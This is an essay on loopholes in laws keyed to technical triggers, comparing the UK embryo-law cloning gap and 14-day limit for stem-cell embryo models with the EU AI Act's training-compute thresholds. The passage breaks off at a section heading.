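# Loopholes in laws tied to a specific technical event or method: embryo law and AI thresholds

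## How a legal trigger and its purpose come apart

In the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, the UK Parliament banned licences for replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, in order to prevent cloning. The ban did not cover the method that produced Dolly the sheep six years later, which puts a nucleus into an unfertilised egg rather than an embryo.

The target of a law is the harm or activity the lawmaker wants to address, here cloning. The trigger is the fact named in the law that makes its duties or prohibitions apply, here an operation on a cell of an embryo. A trigger is technical when it consists of a technical event, a method or a measured quantity. Examples are fertilisation and the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, which the EU's AI Act of 2024 uses to identify the models subject to the heaviest duties. Trigger and target usually go together when a law is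 drafted, or the drafter believes that they do, but nothing in the wording keeps them together afterwards. Tax and company lawyers have dealt with this problem for a long time. It arose in embryo law around 2000, and in AI law almost from the start.

### Why lawmakers use technical triggers

A legislature could prohibit the target itself, such as cloning a human being or releasing a dangerous model. Somebody would then have to decide, case by case and usually after the event, what counts as cloning or as dangerous. Legal theorists treat this as a choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before anyone acts (drive at no more than 50 km/h), while an adjudicator decides a standard's content after someone has acted (drive with care).

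Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create than standards, because someone has to work out in advance where the line should lie. Standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the judges or officials who later assess what they did. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends partly on how often the law is applied. If it is applied N times, the rule is cheaper when N × (a − b) is greater than c, where a is the cost of applying the standard once, b the cost of applying the rule once, and c the extra cost of drafting the rule. A speed limit easily meets this condition because it is applied so often. A threshold for the very largest AI models, which only a few companies train, has a small N, so it is cheaper than a standard only if it saves a lot each time. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act in line with a rule when they can easily find out what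 it requires of them.

Technical triggers are especially easy to apply. Developers estimate how much computation a training run will use before they start it, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bill. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists both among the main advantages of such triggers. Knowing in advance matters most where a breach brings a penalty, because people should be able to tell whether they are about to commit an offence. When British courts and regulators moved towards broad principles against tax avoidance and misleading accounts, critics objected that the principles were uncertain, worked retrospectively and gave officials too much power. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, reports that one accounting standard based on a principle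 took nine years and four drafts, largely because of such objections.

Two things complicate the case for rules. If technology moves quickly, lawmakers incur the drafting cost c again each time they need to redraw the line. A clear line also helps people who want to get around the law, which is why McBarnet calls the words of a detailed regime "recipes for avoidance". Neither point is quite an argument against rules as such. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, and a more detailed rule may fit its target much better than a crude one, though it takes more work to draft and read.

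### The science in the triggers

Fertilisation is the joining of a sperm and an egg, which are both called gametes. The nucleus is the part of a cell that holds nearly all of its DNA. In cell nuclear replacement, the cloning method in the opening example, scientists replace an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell, so that the egg can begin to develop as an embryo without sperm. Stem cells can keep dividing and can turn into other kinds of cell. Researchers now grow them into embryo models, structures that imitate part or all of an early embryo. At about day 14, an embryo develops the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the start of its body plan.

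An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers against data to improve the model's predictions. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This is a total, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The EU's threshold for the most heavily regulated models is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

Most of that arithmetic usually goes into pre-training, in which the model learns from a broad range of data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often on a narrower set of examples. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that it gains much of the other's ability. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer a request. A single answer takes far less arithmetic than a training run, but using more arithmetic per answer can improve the answers, so a developer can move some of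 the work from training to inference. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that many methods applied after pre-training improve a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

### Four ways in which a trigger fails

Sometimes another method gives the same result. Cloning through an egg is one case, and McBarnet describes a very clear one from British payroll contributions. Financial firms paid part of their salaries as large bonuses in shares, because no national insurance contributions were due on shares. Lawmakers then extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Employers switched to fine wine, which employees could also turn into cash at once but which was not traded on such an exchange. The amendment repeated the original mistake by naming the latest method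 rather than what the methods had in common, which was pay that converts readily into money.

Distillation raises the same worry about compute thresholds, because a model can gain ability by training on another model's outputs, without a comparably large training run of its own. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that distillation, fine-tuning and smaller specialised models may quickly make the EU's thresholds a poor proxy for risk. They wrote for a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, which is a reason to check the argument against the technical record but hardly a reason to dismiss it.

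A law can also fail when it counts time from an event that never happens. The 1990 Act prohibits keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. So that nobody has to look for the streak, the Act treats it as having appeared by the end of the 14-day period beginning on the day "when the gametes are mixed". Neither cloning nor growing an embryo model from stem cells involves mixing gametes, so even if the Act applies to the result, the period has no start date. An inspector would have to look for the streak itself, which may be hard to identify in a structure that develops in an unusual way.

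People also split or relabel an activity so that no part of it triggers the law. When the British government proposed to put value added tax on heating fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax and sold the institution hot water, which was not taxed.

The "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s was a more elaborate device of the same family. Parent companies had to include their subsidiaries in the group's accounts, so that debts and losses could not disappear into a separate firm. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. McBarnet describes how a company could fail both tests and keep control:

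1. B issued two classes of share, half of them ordinary and half preference shares.
2. A took the ordinary shares and A's bank took the preference shares, so that A owned exactly half of the capital and not more.
3. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so that A did not control who sat on the board.
4. Each of A's directors had two votes, and each of the bank's directors had one.

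With three directors on each side, A would win every contested vote by six to three, and B's debts would stay out of A's accounts. The equivalent fear for AI thresholds is that a developer might split up a training run or have another firm do part of it. How serious that is depends on which compute the law counts toward the total. The EU's threshold is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, whereas most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run.

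The last kind of failure can happen without anyone trying to evade the law, because the threshold stays fixed while the technology improves. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer can reach the capability the lawmaker had in mind with a sixteenth of the compute. The threshold can at the same time come to cover too many models. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had done so by the time the article appeared. A threshold at that level would have gone from covering only exceptional models to covering ordinary ones, even as models below it grew more capable.

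### Avoidance, evasion and drift

A trigger can fail through avoidance, evasion or drift, which differ in whether anyone is to blame. Avoidance means arranging one's conduct so that the target occurs without the trigger, and it is lawful unless a law prohibits it. Evasion means meeting the trigger and hiding the fact, which is unlawful. A developer who routes work around a compute threshold is avoiding it, and one who crosses the threshold and reports a false figure is evading it. Drift happens when technological change weakens the link between trigger and target, without anyone trying to get round the law. The gap in the British cloning ban began as drift, since nobody developed cell nuclear replacement to avoid a British statute. Once the gap was public, anyone who chose that method because of the gap would have been avoiding the law. Inspection and penalties deal with evasion, but they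 do nothing about drift, and little about avoidance until a court has held that the arrangement falls within the law.

McBarnet, drawing partly on joint research with Christopher Whelan, calls the deliberate form "creative compliance", which means keeping to the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. It requires both loose wording and people who treat the law as raw material to work on and have the money or expertise to do so. She notes that their claim to legality is only a claim until a court rules on it, and that it often succeeds because no one contests it. Her evidence comes from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in tax and financial reporting, where the reward for avoidance is immediate and large. AI developers have the resources she describes, and a threshold that triggers costly duties would give them a motive. But the idea that they would behave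 like the designers of orphan subsidiaries is still an inference from tax and financial reporting.

A trigger can also catch conduct that does no harm. In 1981 British prosecutors won a case against directors who had included a company in their group accounts before fully acquiring it. The directors argued that they already controlled it in practice and that including it gave a true picture, which is what group accounts are for. The government then issued a statement insisting that companies follow the definitions strictly. This strictness created a loophole, because advisers cited the episode in defence of orphan subsidiaries, arguing that directors could not lawfully include a company that did not meet the definition.

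How much a false alarm matters depends on what the trigger leads to. A compute threshold that only requires reporting and testing means some paperwork and delay for the developer of a harmless model, but a ban at the same threshold would be a much greater burden. The case for using compute as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny, depends largely on this difference.

### Questions for the drafter

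Anyone drafting or judging a technical trigger must first identify its target, which lawmakers often leave vague. A ban on nuclear replacement might be aimed at the birth of a cloned child or at the laboratory work that precedes it, and the two call for different triggers. The next step is to check whether the target can occur without the trigger. Fertilisation seemed necessary for creating an embryo but turned out not to be. A drafter who relies on a number must also settle what counts towards it, over what period and across which firms, since the orphan subsidiary depended entirely on the difference between half and more than half.

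If the trigger still fails, a court may have to decide whether to fill the gap. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords had to decide whether an embryo made from an unfertilised egg fell under a definition that referred to completed fertilisation. The directors prosecuted in 1981 had also asked a court to put the purpose of the law ahead of its wording, and they lost.

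A legislature can try to close such a loophole by passing a new definition, giving an authority the power to move the line, or describing the target by what it is or does, whatever method produced it. Parliament tried a broad description of this kind for subsidiaries in 1989. The test became whether one company actually exercised control over another, and Parliament deliberately did not define those words further. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures split 50–50. They claimed that neither partner exercised control, and the ventures stayed off both partners' accounts.

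## The UK cloning gap, 1990 to 2008

Whether British law covered cloning depended on two phrases in the 1990 Act. Section 1(1) defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and treated fertilisation as complete once the egg had become two cells. An egg in the process of fertilisation also counted as an embryo. Almost everything else in the Act depended on this definition, because nobody could create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator for fertility treatment and embryo research. Under section 3(3)(d), no licence could authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from a cell of any person or embryo.

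### Why the Dolly method fell outside both phrases

The scientists who produced Dolly removed the nucleus from an unfertilised sheep egg and used an electric pulse to fuse the egg with a cell from another sheep's mammary gland. Chemical signals then caused an embryo to start developing. Pattinson and Kind (2017) report in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* that only one of 277 attempts led to a birth.

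Cloning uses no sperm, so there is no fertilisation and the result cannot be an embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Section 3(3)(d) does not cover the method because no embryo exists until the donor's DNA is inside the egg, and by then the replacement is over.

Pattinson and Kind found a further mismatch that the courts did not consider. Section 3(3)(d) refers to a nucleus "taken from a cell", but the scientists fused the whole mammary cell with the egg. The judges, like many British school textbooks, believed that the scientists had extracted the cell's nucleus and transplanted it. The usual name, cell nuclear replacement, is also slightly misleading. Pattinson and Kind taught the real procedure to a group of 16- and 17-year-olds, who then staged the case as a mock appeal. The students acting for the government argued that the ban could not apply to a complete cell. When a law's wording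 follows a laboratory procedure this closely, its scope can depend on a detail that judges get wrong.

### Nineteen days in 2001

For several years the authorities acted as if there were no gap. Soon after Dolly's birth was announced in 1997, the HFEA declared that using the technique on human cells required a licence and that it would issue none for treatment. In 2000 Sir Liam Donaldson, the Chief Medical Officer, assumed in a report on stem cell research that the Act covered cloned embryos, and the government proceeded on the same assumption.

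Bruno Quintavalle then applied for judicial review on behalf of the ProLife Alliance, a group opposed to cloning and to any research that destroys embryos. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the application reached the High Court on 26 January 2001, around the time new regulations widened the purposes for which embryo research could be licensed. The Alliance asked the court to declare that cloned embryos were outside the Act, hoping this would force Parliament to ban cloning completely. The government, which wanted to allow some cloning for research, argued that the Act already covered them.

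The Alliance won its case on 15 November 2001. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane held that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act, because no fertilisation had taken place. He also rejected the Alliance's fallback argument that section 3(3)(d) banned the technique. He applied both phrases as written, so anyone could clone a human embryo without a licence.

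Ministers had not expected this. The minister told peers that the government's legal advice had been that a court would look to the Act's purpose, which was to regulate the creation and use of embryos, rather than to its literal words (*HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60*, 2001). The higher courts later did so. In the meantime, the HFEA could no longer prevent the birth of a cloned child by refusing a licence, because nobody needed one.

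Parliament closed that part of the gap nineteen days after the judgment. According to the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), the government introduced the Bill on 21 November, the Lords took its remaining stages on 26 November, the Commons passed it on 29 November and it received Royal Assent on 4 December. The Act made it an offence to place in a woman a human embryo "created other than by fertilisation", in the notes' words, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison, a fine or both. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a prosecution needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

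The offence covered only placing the embryo in a woman, not creating a cloned embryo, keeping it or experimenting on it. Lord Brennan tried to extend it at the committee stage. His amendment, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc106-30* (2001), would have treated anyone who created or kept such an embryo without an HFEA licence as having intended to commit the new offence. The Act as passed contained no such provision.

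The emergency law also used fertilisation as its dividing line, although a judge had just shown the problem with doing so. This time the absence of fertilisation triggered the offence, which covered the method used to create Dolly. But the offence still depended on the method, and splitting an early embryo in two also produces clones. Those embryos come from fertilisation, so the Act's wording did not cover them. The Council of Europe had already written a ban that avoids this problem. Its protocol on cloning prohibits any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", and it defines genetic identity as sharing the same set of nuclear genes.

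### The two appeals

The government appealed, and on 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on the definition. Independent Catholic News reports that the main argument of the government's barrister, Kenneth Parker QC, was that cell nuclear replacement "creates an organism which is exactly the same as an embryo". The three judges accepted this. They read the definition as though it required completed fertilisation only "if it is produced by fertilisation". *UK judges reverse decision on cloned embryos* (Dyer, 2002) reports that they linked their freedom in interpreting the text to the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires courts to read statutes in line with human rights where they can. They agreed with Mr Justice Crane that the ban in section 3(3)(d) did not apply.

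Quintavalle appealed to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, which reached the same result in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* on 13 March 2003. Lord Bingham gave the leading opinion, and his reasoning on the definition had roughly four steps.

1. A court should read a disputed provision in the context of the whole statute, and the statute in the context of the situation that led to it. If judges concentrate too narrowly on the wording, drafters will feel obliged to provide for every contingency, and the court may frustrate what Parliament was trying to do.
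2. Parliament passed this Act to protect live human embryos created outside the body. How somebody made them was not the point.
3. The words "where fertilisation is complete" therefore fix the time from which the Act protects an embryo. They do not say which embryos it protects.
4. Parliament had not provided for cloned embryos, so the court had to ask whether they came within its intention. Lord Bingham thought that they did.

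Lord Bingham used two tests that Lord Wilberforce had set out in a 1981 case about nurses and a new method of abortion. A court may extend a statute to new facts if they belong to "the same genus of facts" as those Parliament legislated for, or if the statute has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. Lord Bingham held that cloned and fertilised embryos were of the same genus and that the statute's purpose was clear.

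Lord Steyn reached the same result. According to Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, he described two ways to reconcile it with the statute's wording. The court could treat the reference to fertilisation as merely an illustration, with no legal effect, or it could add the same condition as the Court of Appeal. He slightly preferred the first because it "requires no verbal manipulation".

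The Lords then considered section 3(3)(d), and here Lord Bingham read the words literally. He held that the Dolly method did not replace the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, because no embryo exists until the replacement has happened. That is correct as a matter of language and biology, as was Mr Justice Crane's view of the definition.

| Definition, s 1(1) | Ban, s 3(3)(d) | Position of a cloned human embryo | Who took this view |
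|---|---|---|---|
| Read by its words | Read by its words | Outside the Act; nobody needs a licence | High Court |
| Read by its purpose | Read by its words | Inside the Act; the HFEA may license research | Court of Appeal and House of Lords |
| Read by its purpose | Read by its purpose | Inside the Act; no licence is possible | ProLife Alliance, as its fallback |

### Why read one phrase by its purpose and the other by its letter?

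The strength of the Alliance's fallback argument depends on what section 3(3)(d) was for. *Never mind the law on cloning*, a commentary from the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with genetics and fertility, says Parliament clearly designed the section to outlaw human cloning. If that is right, the fallback was as good as the government's main argument, because both relied on extending an obvious purpose to a method that the drafter had missed.

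Pattinson and Kind defend the result by proposing a different purpose. Replacing the nucleus of an embryo destroys an embryo, whereas the Dolly method creates one, so the section may have followed from the Act's view that embryos deserve special respect. They also consider the Alliance's argument circular, because a court would be adding words to section 3(3)(d) to serve a purpose it had inferred from the same section. The purpose of the Act's definition of an embryo, by contrast, was supported by evidence from outside the clause. The long title described a law about human embryos in general, and the Warnock Report, the 1984 inquiry on which Parliament based the Act, had said that the human embryo "ought to have a special status". The circularity is a real problem for the Alliance's argument, though evidence from the 1990 debates could in principle resolve it.

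Apart from Lord Bingham's stated ground, there is also a practical case for reading the definition and the ban differently. A literal reading of the definition left cloned embryos almost unregulated, and Kelly mentions that someone might place one inside an animal. A literal reading of the ban in section 3(3)(d) left them under the HFEA, which could still refuse a licence, and by 2003 the emergency Act had made it a crime to implant one. A mistake about the purpose of the ban would therefore have done less harm than a mistake about the purpose of the definition.

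### What the objectors said

After the Court of Appeal's decision, Quintavalle complained that the court had "usurped the functions of Parliament", as the Progress Educational Trust reported in *cloned embryos are covered by uk law*. The objectors also disagreed with the judges about what Parliament had known. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to separate fertilised from unfertilised embryos, since it "was unaware that the latter alternative was physically possible". A reply from the objectors' side, *shoddy judgement from law lords*, also published by the Trust, calls this "complete rubbish". The Warnock Report mentions the creation of embryos by nuclear replacement, without fertilisation. Scientists had also cloned mammals by some methods before 1990, and according to the reply, the judges had heard this repeatedly at the hearing and in the written evidence. On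 this argument, if Parliament could tell the two kinds of embryo apart and still wrote "fertilisation", it chose the word deliberately and courts should not override that choice.

The factual part of this argument looks strong. Section 3(3)(d) shows that the drafter was thinking of nuclear replacement, and the Danish embryologist Steen Willadsen had reported in 1986 that he had cloned sheep by putting cells from early embryos into eggs without nuclei. Nobody had done this with an adult cell or with human cells, but "unaware" was too strong a word.

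Even if the technique was known, Parliament probably did not deliberately leave cloning through an egg out of the Act. If it had meant to confine the Act to fertilised embryos, it would have chosen to forbid anyone, even with a licence, to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell, while letting anyone make a new embryo by the same operation on an egg without a licence. There is no obvious reason to want both. It is more likely that people regarded cloning through an egg as a remote prospect and did not check how the Act's definition of an embryo would apply to it.

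A Lords debate provides a small piece of evidence for the same reading. In Hansard's *HL Deb 06 February 1990 vol 515 cc711-26* (1990), Lord Kilbracken proposed cutting most of the clause so that it referred simply to a live human embryo after the appearance of a two cell zygote. He called this a matter of drafting and said he had tried before to cut words from legislation. He evidently thought the reference to fertilisation only marked a point in time, as Lord Bingham did thirteen years later. One peer's view does not settle what Parliament meant, and Parliament kept the words. His version could also have been challenged, because a zygote ordinarily means a fertilised egg, and a litigant could have made the same argument about that word.

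Even if the gap was an oversight, it does not follow that judges may repair it, and Kelly doubts the Lords' claim that they only interpreted the Act. He points out that the meaning of "fertilisation" had not changed since 1990 and that the word cannot cover an embryo that nobody fertilised. In his view, the Lords "recast" the statute by treating it as if Parliament had worded it differently. Ignoring words rewrites a statute as much as adding them does, so Lord Steyn's preference for ignoring them makes no real difference. Kelly also notes that Lord Wilberforce had qualified his tests with the warning that judges "cannot fill gaps" by asking what Parliament would have done about a case it had not contemplated. Lord Phillips, who presided in the Court of Appeal, did almost exactly this when he remarked that Parliament would certainly have included the technique if it had known of it in 1990.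 According to Pattinson and Kind, most academic commentators thought that the Act did not cover cloned embryos.

Widening the definition of an embryo in court also deprives people of fair notice. Creating an embryo without a licence is an offence, so a wider definition makes more conduct criminal, and court rulings normally apply to past conduct as well. A scientist who cloned an embryo in December 2001, relying on the High Court's ruling, would have learned in January 2002 that the work had needed a licence all along. The case was a challenge to government policy, so nobody was on trial. The judges might have been less willing to extend the definition with a defendant in front of them.

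The speed of the emergency Act also weakens the case for letting courts close the gap themselves. Courts sometimes justify a bold reading of a statute by the danger of leaving a gap open until Parliament acts, and here Parliament had needed less than three weeks. But the Act dealt only with the question on which nearly everyone agreed. Cloning for research divided people much more, and a Bill on it would have been slower and less predictable. That is presumably why the Alliance wanted one and the government preferred to appeal.

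### What the ruling did not repair

The Lords brought cloned embryos into the Act, but other provisions had their own triggers. Lord Phillips identified three gaps that would remain even if the government won. One was the time limit on keeping embryos, which ran from the mixing of gametes, which does not happen in cloning. Another was the requirement for written consent, which applied to people who provided gametes for the creation of an embryo. A person who gives a skin cell provides no gamete, so the Act as worded would have allowed a laboratory to clone the cell without that person's agreement.

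Lord Phillips thought that the gaps either had no practical importance or could be closed by the HFEA through its licence terms, and the Lords' approach left the matter there too. Pattinson and Kind would have read "fertilisation" as the creation of a working embryo by joining genetic material, and given "gamete" a matching sense, so that the time limit and the consent rule applied without action by the HFEA. Their reading is more consistent than Lord Bingham's, which left more to the HFEA, but it departs further from the statute's language by giving two ordinary scientific words meanings that scientists would not recognise.

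The Alliance, for its part, did not get its ban. The HFEA went on to license research on cloned embryos under the old Act.

### The 2008 wording

Parliament rewrote the definitions in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, which began as a Bill in the House of Lords on 8 November 2007. The 2008 Act amended the 1990 Act and repealed the emergency Act of 2001, with effect from October 2009.

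| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What an embryo is | "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" | "a live human embryo", excluding mixtures of human and animal material, which have their own rules |
| When protection begins | also covers an egg "in the process of fertilisation" | also covers an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo" |
| Embryos created outside the body | those where "fertilisation began outside the human body" | those where fertilisation "or any other process by which the embryo was created" began there |
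| Nuclear replacement | section 3(3)(d): no licence for replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell | Parliament removed section 3(3)(d) |
| Placing an embryo in a woman | 2001 Act: a crime if the embryo was created otherwise than by fertilisation | a crime unless it is a "permitted embryo" |

The first change wrote Lord Bingham's conclusion into the Act. The definition of an embryo no longer depends on how it was created, so the argument that Mr Justice Crane accepted is no longer available. The phrase "any other process" covers the period before an embryo exists, and applies to an egg in the course of cloning just as the old wording applied to an egg in the course of fertilisation. It also makes the distinction between whole cells and extracted nuclei irrelevant, because any process counts if it can result in an embryo. *Principal terms used*, the current text of section 1, repeats the phrase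 in the rule on embryos created outside the body, so that the same gap would not open there.

For pregnancy, Parliament kept a narrow technical description but made it a condition of permission. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* summarises a permitted embryo as one created by the fertilisation of an egg from a woman's ovaries by sperm from a man's testes. Nobody may have altered its DNA or added cells to it. The old section 3(3)(d) banned one method and left all others to the regulator. Under the new rule, placing an embryo in a woman is unlawful by default if the embryo was created by a method Parliament has not thought of. A developer of a new cloning technique cannot get around this rule by avoiding fertilisation, because the rule requires it.

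However, the default also prohibits useful techniques. Mitochondrial replacement, which substitutes healthy mitochondria from a donor so that a mother does not pass on a disease, involves no cloning, but the Act did not class the resulting embryo as permitted. The Act let ministers make an exception by regulations, with Parliament's approval. They did so in 2015, and the HFEA approved the first application in June 2017. The wait was arguably justified for treatments that nobody had shown to be safe in 2008. It would be harder to justify in a field where most new methods are harmless.

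The rewritten definition is circular, since it defines an embryo as a live human embryo. The 2003 case did not require a fuller definition because everyone agreed that cloning through an egg produces one. The extension to other processes applies only to "an egg", so it does not cover a structure that researchers grow from stem cells without an egg. The ban on placing anything but a permitted embryo in a woman would apply to such a structure only if it counted as an embryo.

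## The 14-day limit and embryo models made from stem cells

British law allows scientists to keep a human embryo in the laboratory until the primitive streak appears or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first. Most countries that permit embryo research have the same limit. It caused few problems for decades, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for that long. Laboratories now can, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine. Researchers now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it.

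Embryo models pose another problem for the 14-day limit. After about a week in a dish, some of them have tissues like those of a three-week-old embryo.

### Why the streak, and why day 14

The members of the Warnock Committee disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and some dissented from the decision to allow research. The majority needed a stopping point it could defend to people with very different views. *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* (Aach, Lunshof, Iyer and Church, 2017) traces the majority's choice mainly to a worry about pain. The committee's report set out a utilitarian argument that what happens to an embryo does not count morally while the embryo cannot feel pain. Feeling pain requires a nervous system, which starts to form in neurulation, when a sheet of cells folds into the neural tube, the beginnings of the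 brain and spinal cord. The committee could have allowed research until nerves begin to work, much later, but it chose the start of neurulation and then moved the limit a few days earlier for safety, to the appearance of the primitive streak.

In 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel accepted the same limit, reasoning that an embryo has no neural tissue before the streak appears. According to Aach and colleagues, both bodies chose the streak because it reliably comes before the features that do matter, and because it gives researchers an unambiguous point at which to stop. Neither body thought the streak mattered in itself. The number of days is even easier to check, since an inspector needs only the laboratory's records.

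Besides pain, another reason for the limit was individuality. Until about the time the primitive streak appears, an embryo can still split into twins or fuse with another embryo, so some people conclude that it is not yet an individual. Aach and colleagues give this argument less weight than the one about pain. They probably understate its part in the British report, where the paragraph recommending the limit describes the streak as the start of the embryo's individual development. The reason behind the limit affects how a drafter would treat a structure that has a streak but no prospect of nerves. If the aim is to prevent pain, there is no need to restrict such a structure. If the aim is to protect individuals, the structure is much harder to classify, because a laboratory might be able to split or merge such structures at will.

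In 2008 Parliament moved the start of the 14 days from the mixing of the gametes to the day the process of creating the embryo began, not counting any time in storage. That gave cloned embryos a starting date, but it would not settle when the 14 days begin for a structure grown from stem cells. Its creation might begin when a researcher places the cells in a dish, when she adds the signal that makes them organise, or years earlier, when somebody derived the cell line.

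### How an engineered structure could miss the limit

A natural embryo passes through its stages in a fixed order, so a law that stops it at an early stage also keeps it from all the later ones. Aach and colleagues, who were developing stem-cell and tissue-engineering methods themselves, argue that a laboratory could assemble a structure in a different order. In their example, a researcher turns stem cells into the three germ layers, from which all the organs grow, and prints them into a disc with cells that send the right chemical signals. The disc goes straight to neurulation and might eventually be able to feel pain, but it never forms the streak that should have ended the experiment.

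They say that moving the limit to a later stage would not help, because engineers could bypass that stage too. They compare the present rule to a stop sign on a road and propose a fence around the territory instead.

Their own laboratory had already run into this problem with an experiment in 2011. It stripped the cells out of mouse embryos and injected human stem cells into the scaffold that remained, hoping that signals left there would turn them into many tissues at once. The researchers realised that a primitive heart might begin to nourish a primitive brain, and they asked their institution's oversight committee for advice. The committee found that the experiment did not breach the guidelines. The work stopped largely because the researchers could not get enough nutrients through the scaffold.

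Aach and colleagues therefore want limits on embryo models to depend on the features that cause concern, such as the nerve tissue needed to feel pain, regardless of how the models were made. They do not automatically extend this proposal to natural embryos, which must form the primitive streak as they develop.

One weakness of the argument is that it deals almost entirely with the streak, while the rule also has a day count. If the count applied to the printed disc, the experiment would have to end on day 14 whether or not a streak had formed. The protection this would give depends on how fast such structures develop.

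### What researchers have grown

In 2014, Warmflash and colleagues ran the experiment that prompted the argument. They grew human stem cells in colonies of a fixed size and shape and treated them with BMP4, a signalling protein that helps start the formation of the body plan. Aach and colleagues describe how the colonies formed ordered layers of cells from all three germ layers and a version of the primitive streak. Stem cells not confined to such colonies did neither. The streak was circular because it followed the shape of the colony, whereas a natural streak is a line. *Stem cell-based embryo models as a tool for reproductive biology*, a review published in 2026, cautions that the model lacks the spatial organisation and the dynamics of gastrulation, the stage at which an embryo forms its germ layers.

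By 2023 researchers could imitate much more of an embryo. Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel treated some stem cells so they would form supporting tissues, such as those of the yolk sac and placenta, and mixed them with untreated cells. Only about 1 per cent of the resulting clumps organised themselves properly, and after eight days these resembled a complete embryo about 14 days old.

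Another group started with blastoids, models of the hollow ball of cells an embryo forms in its first week, and grew them until day 21. Theunissen Lab's *3D-cultured blastoids model human embryogenesis from pre-implantation to early gastrulation stages* (2023) reports a streak-like structure by day 18. The evidence was that the gene TBXT had switched on in one area. By day 21, the pattern of active genes closely resembled that of a human embryo in its third week.

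A gastruloid is a clump of stem cells that lacks most parts of an embryo. It lengthens and forms a head-to-tail axis without first becoming the flat disc across which a streak normally forms. Yang, Kubo, Qiu and colleagues made human gastruloids with a neural tube and somites, the blocks of tissue that later give rise to the vertebrae and muscles. They judged the gastruloids comparable to a mouse embryo at day 9.5, although some cell types were more advanced than others. These gastruloids are probably the closest anyone has come to the printed disc that Aach and colleagues imagined, though a neural tube is far less developed than a nervous system that could feel anything.

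In 2026 a team led by Jianping Fu at the University of Michigan returned to patterned colonies. ScienceBlog's *The Stem Cells That Grew a Yolk Sac Textbooks Say Shouldn't Exist* describes the method. The researchers stamped sticky circles onto glass, each 0.8 millimetres across, about the width of the embryonic disc when gastrulation begins. They let stem cells settle on the circles and added BMP4. The cells formed three layers with a cavity on either side, one resembling the amniotic sac and the other the yolk sac, and some began to produce blood cells. The University of Michigan's *Stem cell model of human embryo produces yolk sac without hypoblasts* (2026) explains that the yolk sac surprised the researchers because textbooks say it comes from the hypoblast, a type of cell their system cannot make.

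More interesting for a drafter, the model may not have formed a streak. Rambler's *Впервые выращена структура, похожая на ранний эмбрион, из стволовых клеток*, a Russian news report, says that the cells arranged themselves in concentric structures and then in three layers instead. A news report is weak evidence for a point of embryology, and even if it is accurate, whether the model skipped the streak depends on how one recognises a streak. The Michigan team engineered its cells to glow green permanently once they switched on the gene TBXT. Nearly all the mesodermal (middle-layer) cells around the yolk-sac-like cavity were green, as were about half of the cells lining it. These cells had therefore activated the gene that the blastoid researchers took as a sign of a streak, although apparently nobody could see a band.

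Two months later a Chinese team published a model that forms a much more conventional streak. Yu Leqian of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Zoology led the team, according to the academy's *Researchers Build Human Disc-Gastruloid Model to Recreate Early Primitive Streak Formation* (2026). The team worked out what three kinds of supporting cell do. According to the Beijing government, one triggers gastrulation, another keeps the cells from developing chaotically, and the third guides new organ cells to their places. The team used this knowledge to build a disc in which a streak-like groove appeared within 72 hours. New Atlas' *World first* reports that more than 80 per cent of the models developed successfully, and that they formed neural tubes, a primitive gut and a heart chamber that beat by itself. It also claims that no earlier model had produced a streak-like structure, but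 the 2023 blastoids had.

Work on monkeys suggests that embryo models could develop much further. Peking University's *Continuous modeling of primate embryogenesis from totipotency to early organogenesis* (2026) reports that macaque stem cells, reprogrammed to resemble cells from an embryo's first few divisions, formed blastoids, went through gastrulation and began making organs on their own. The structures included tissue like a neural tube and tissue that beat like a heart.

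### Does the day count catch what the streak misses?

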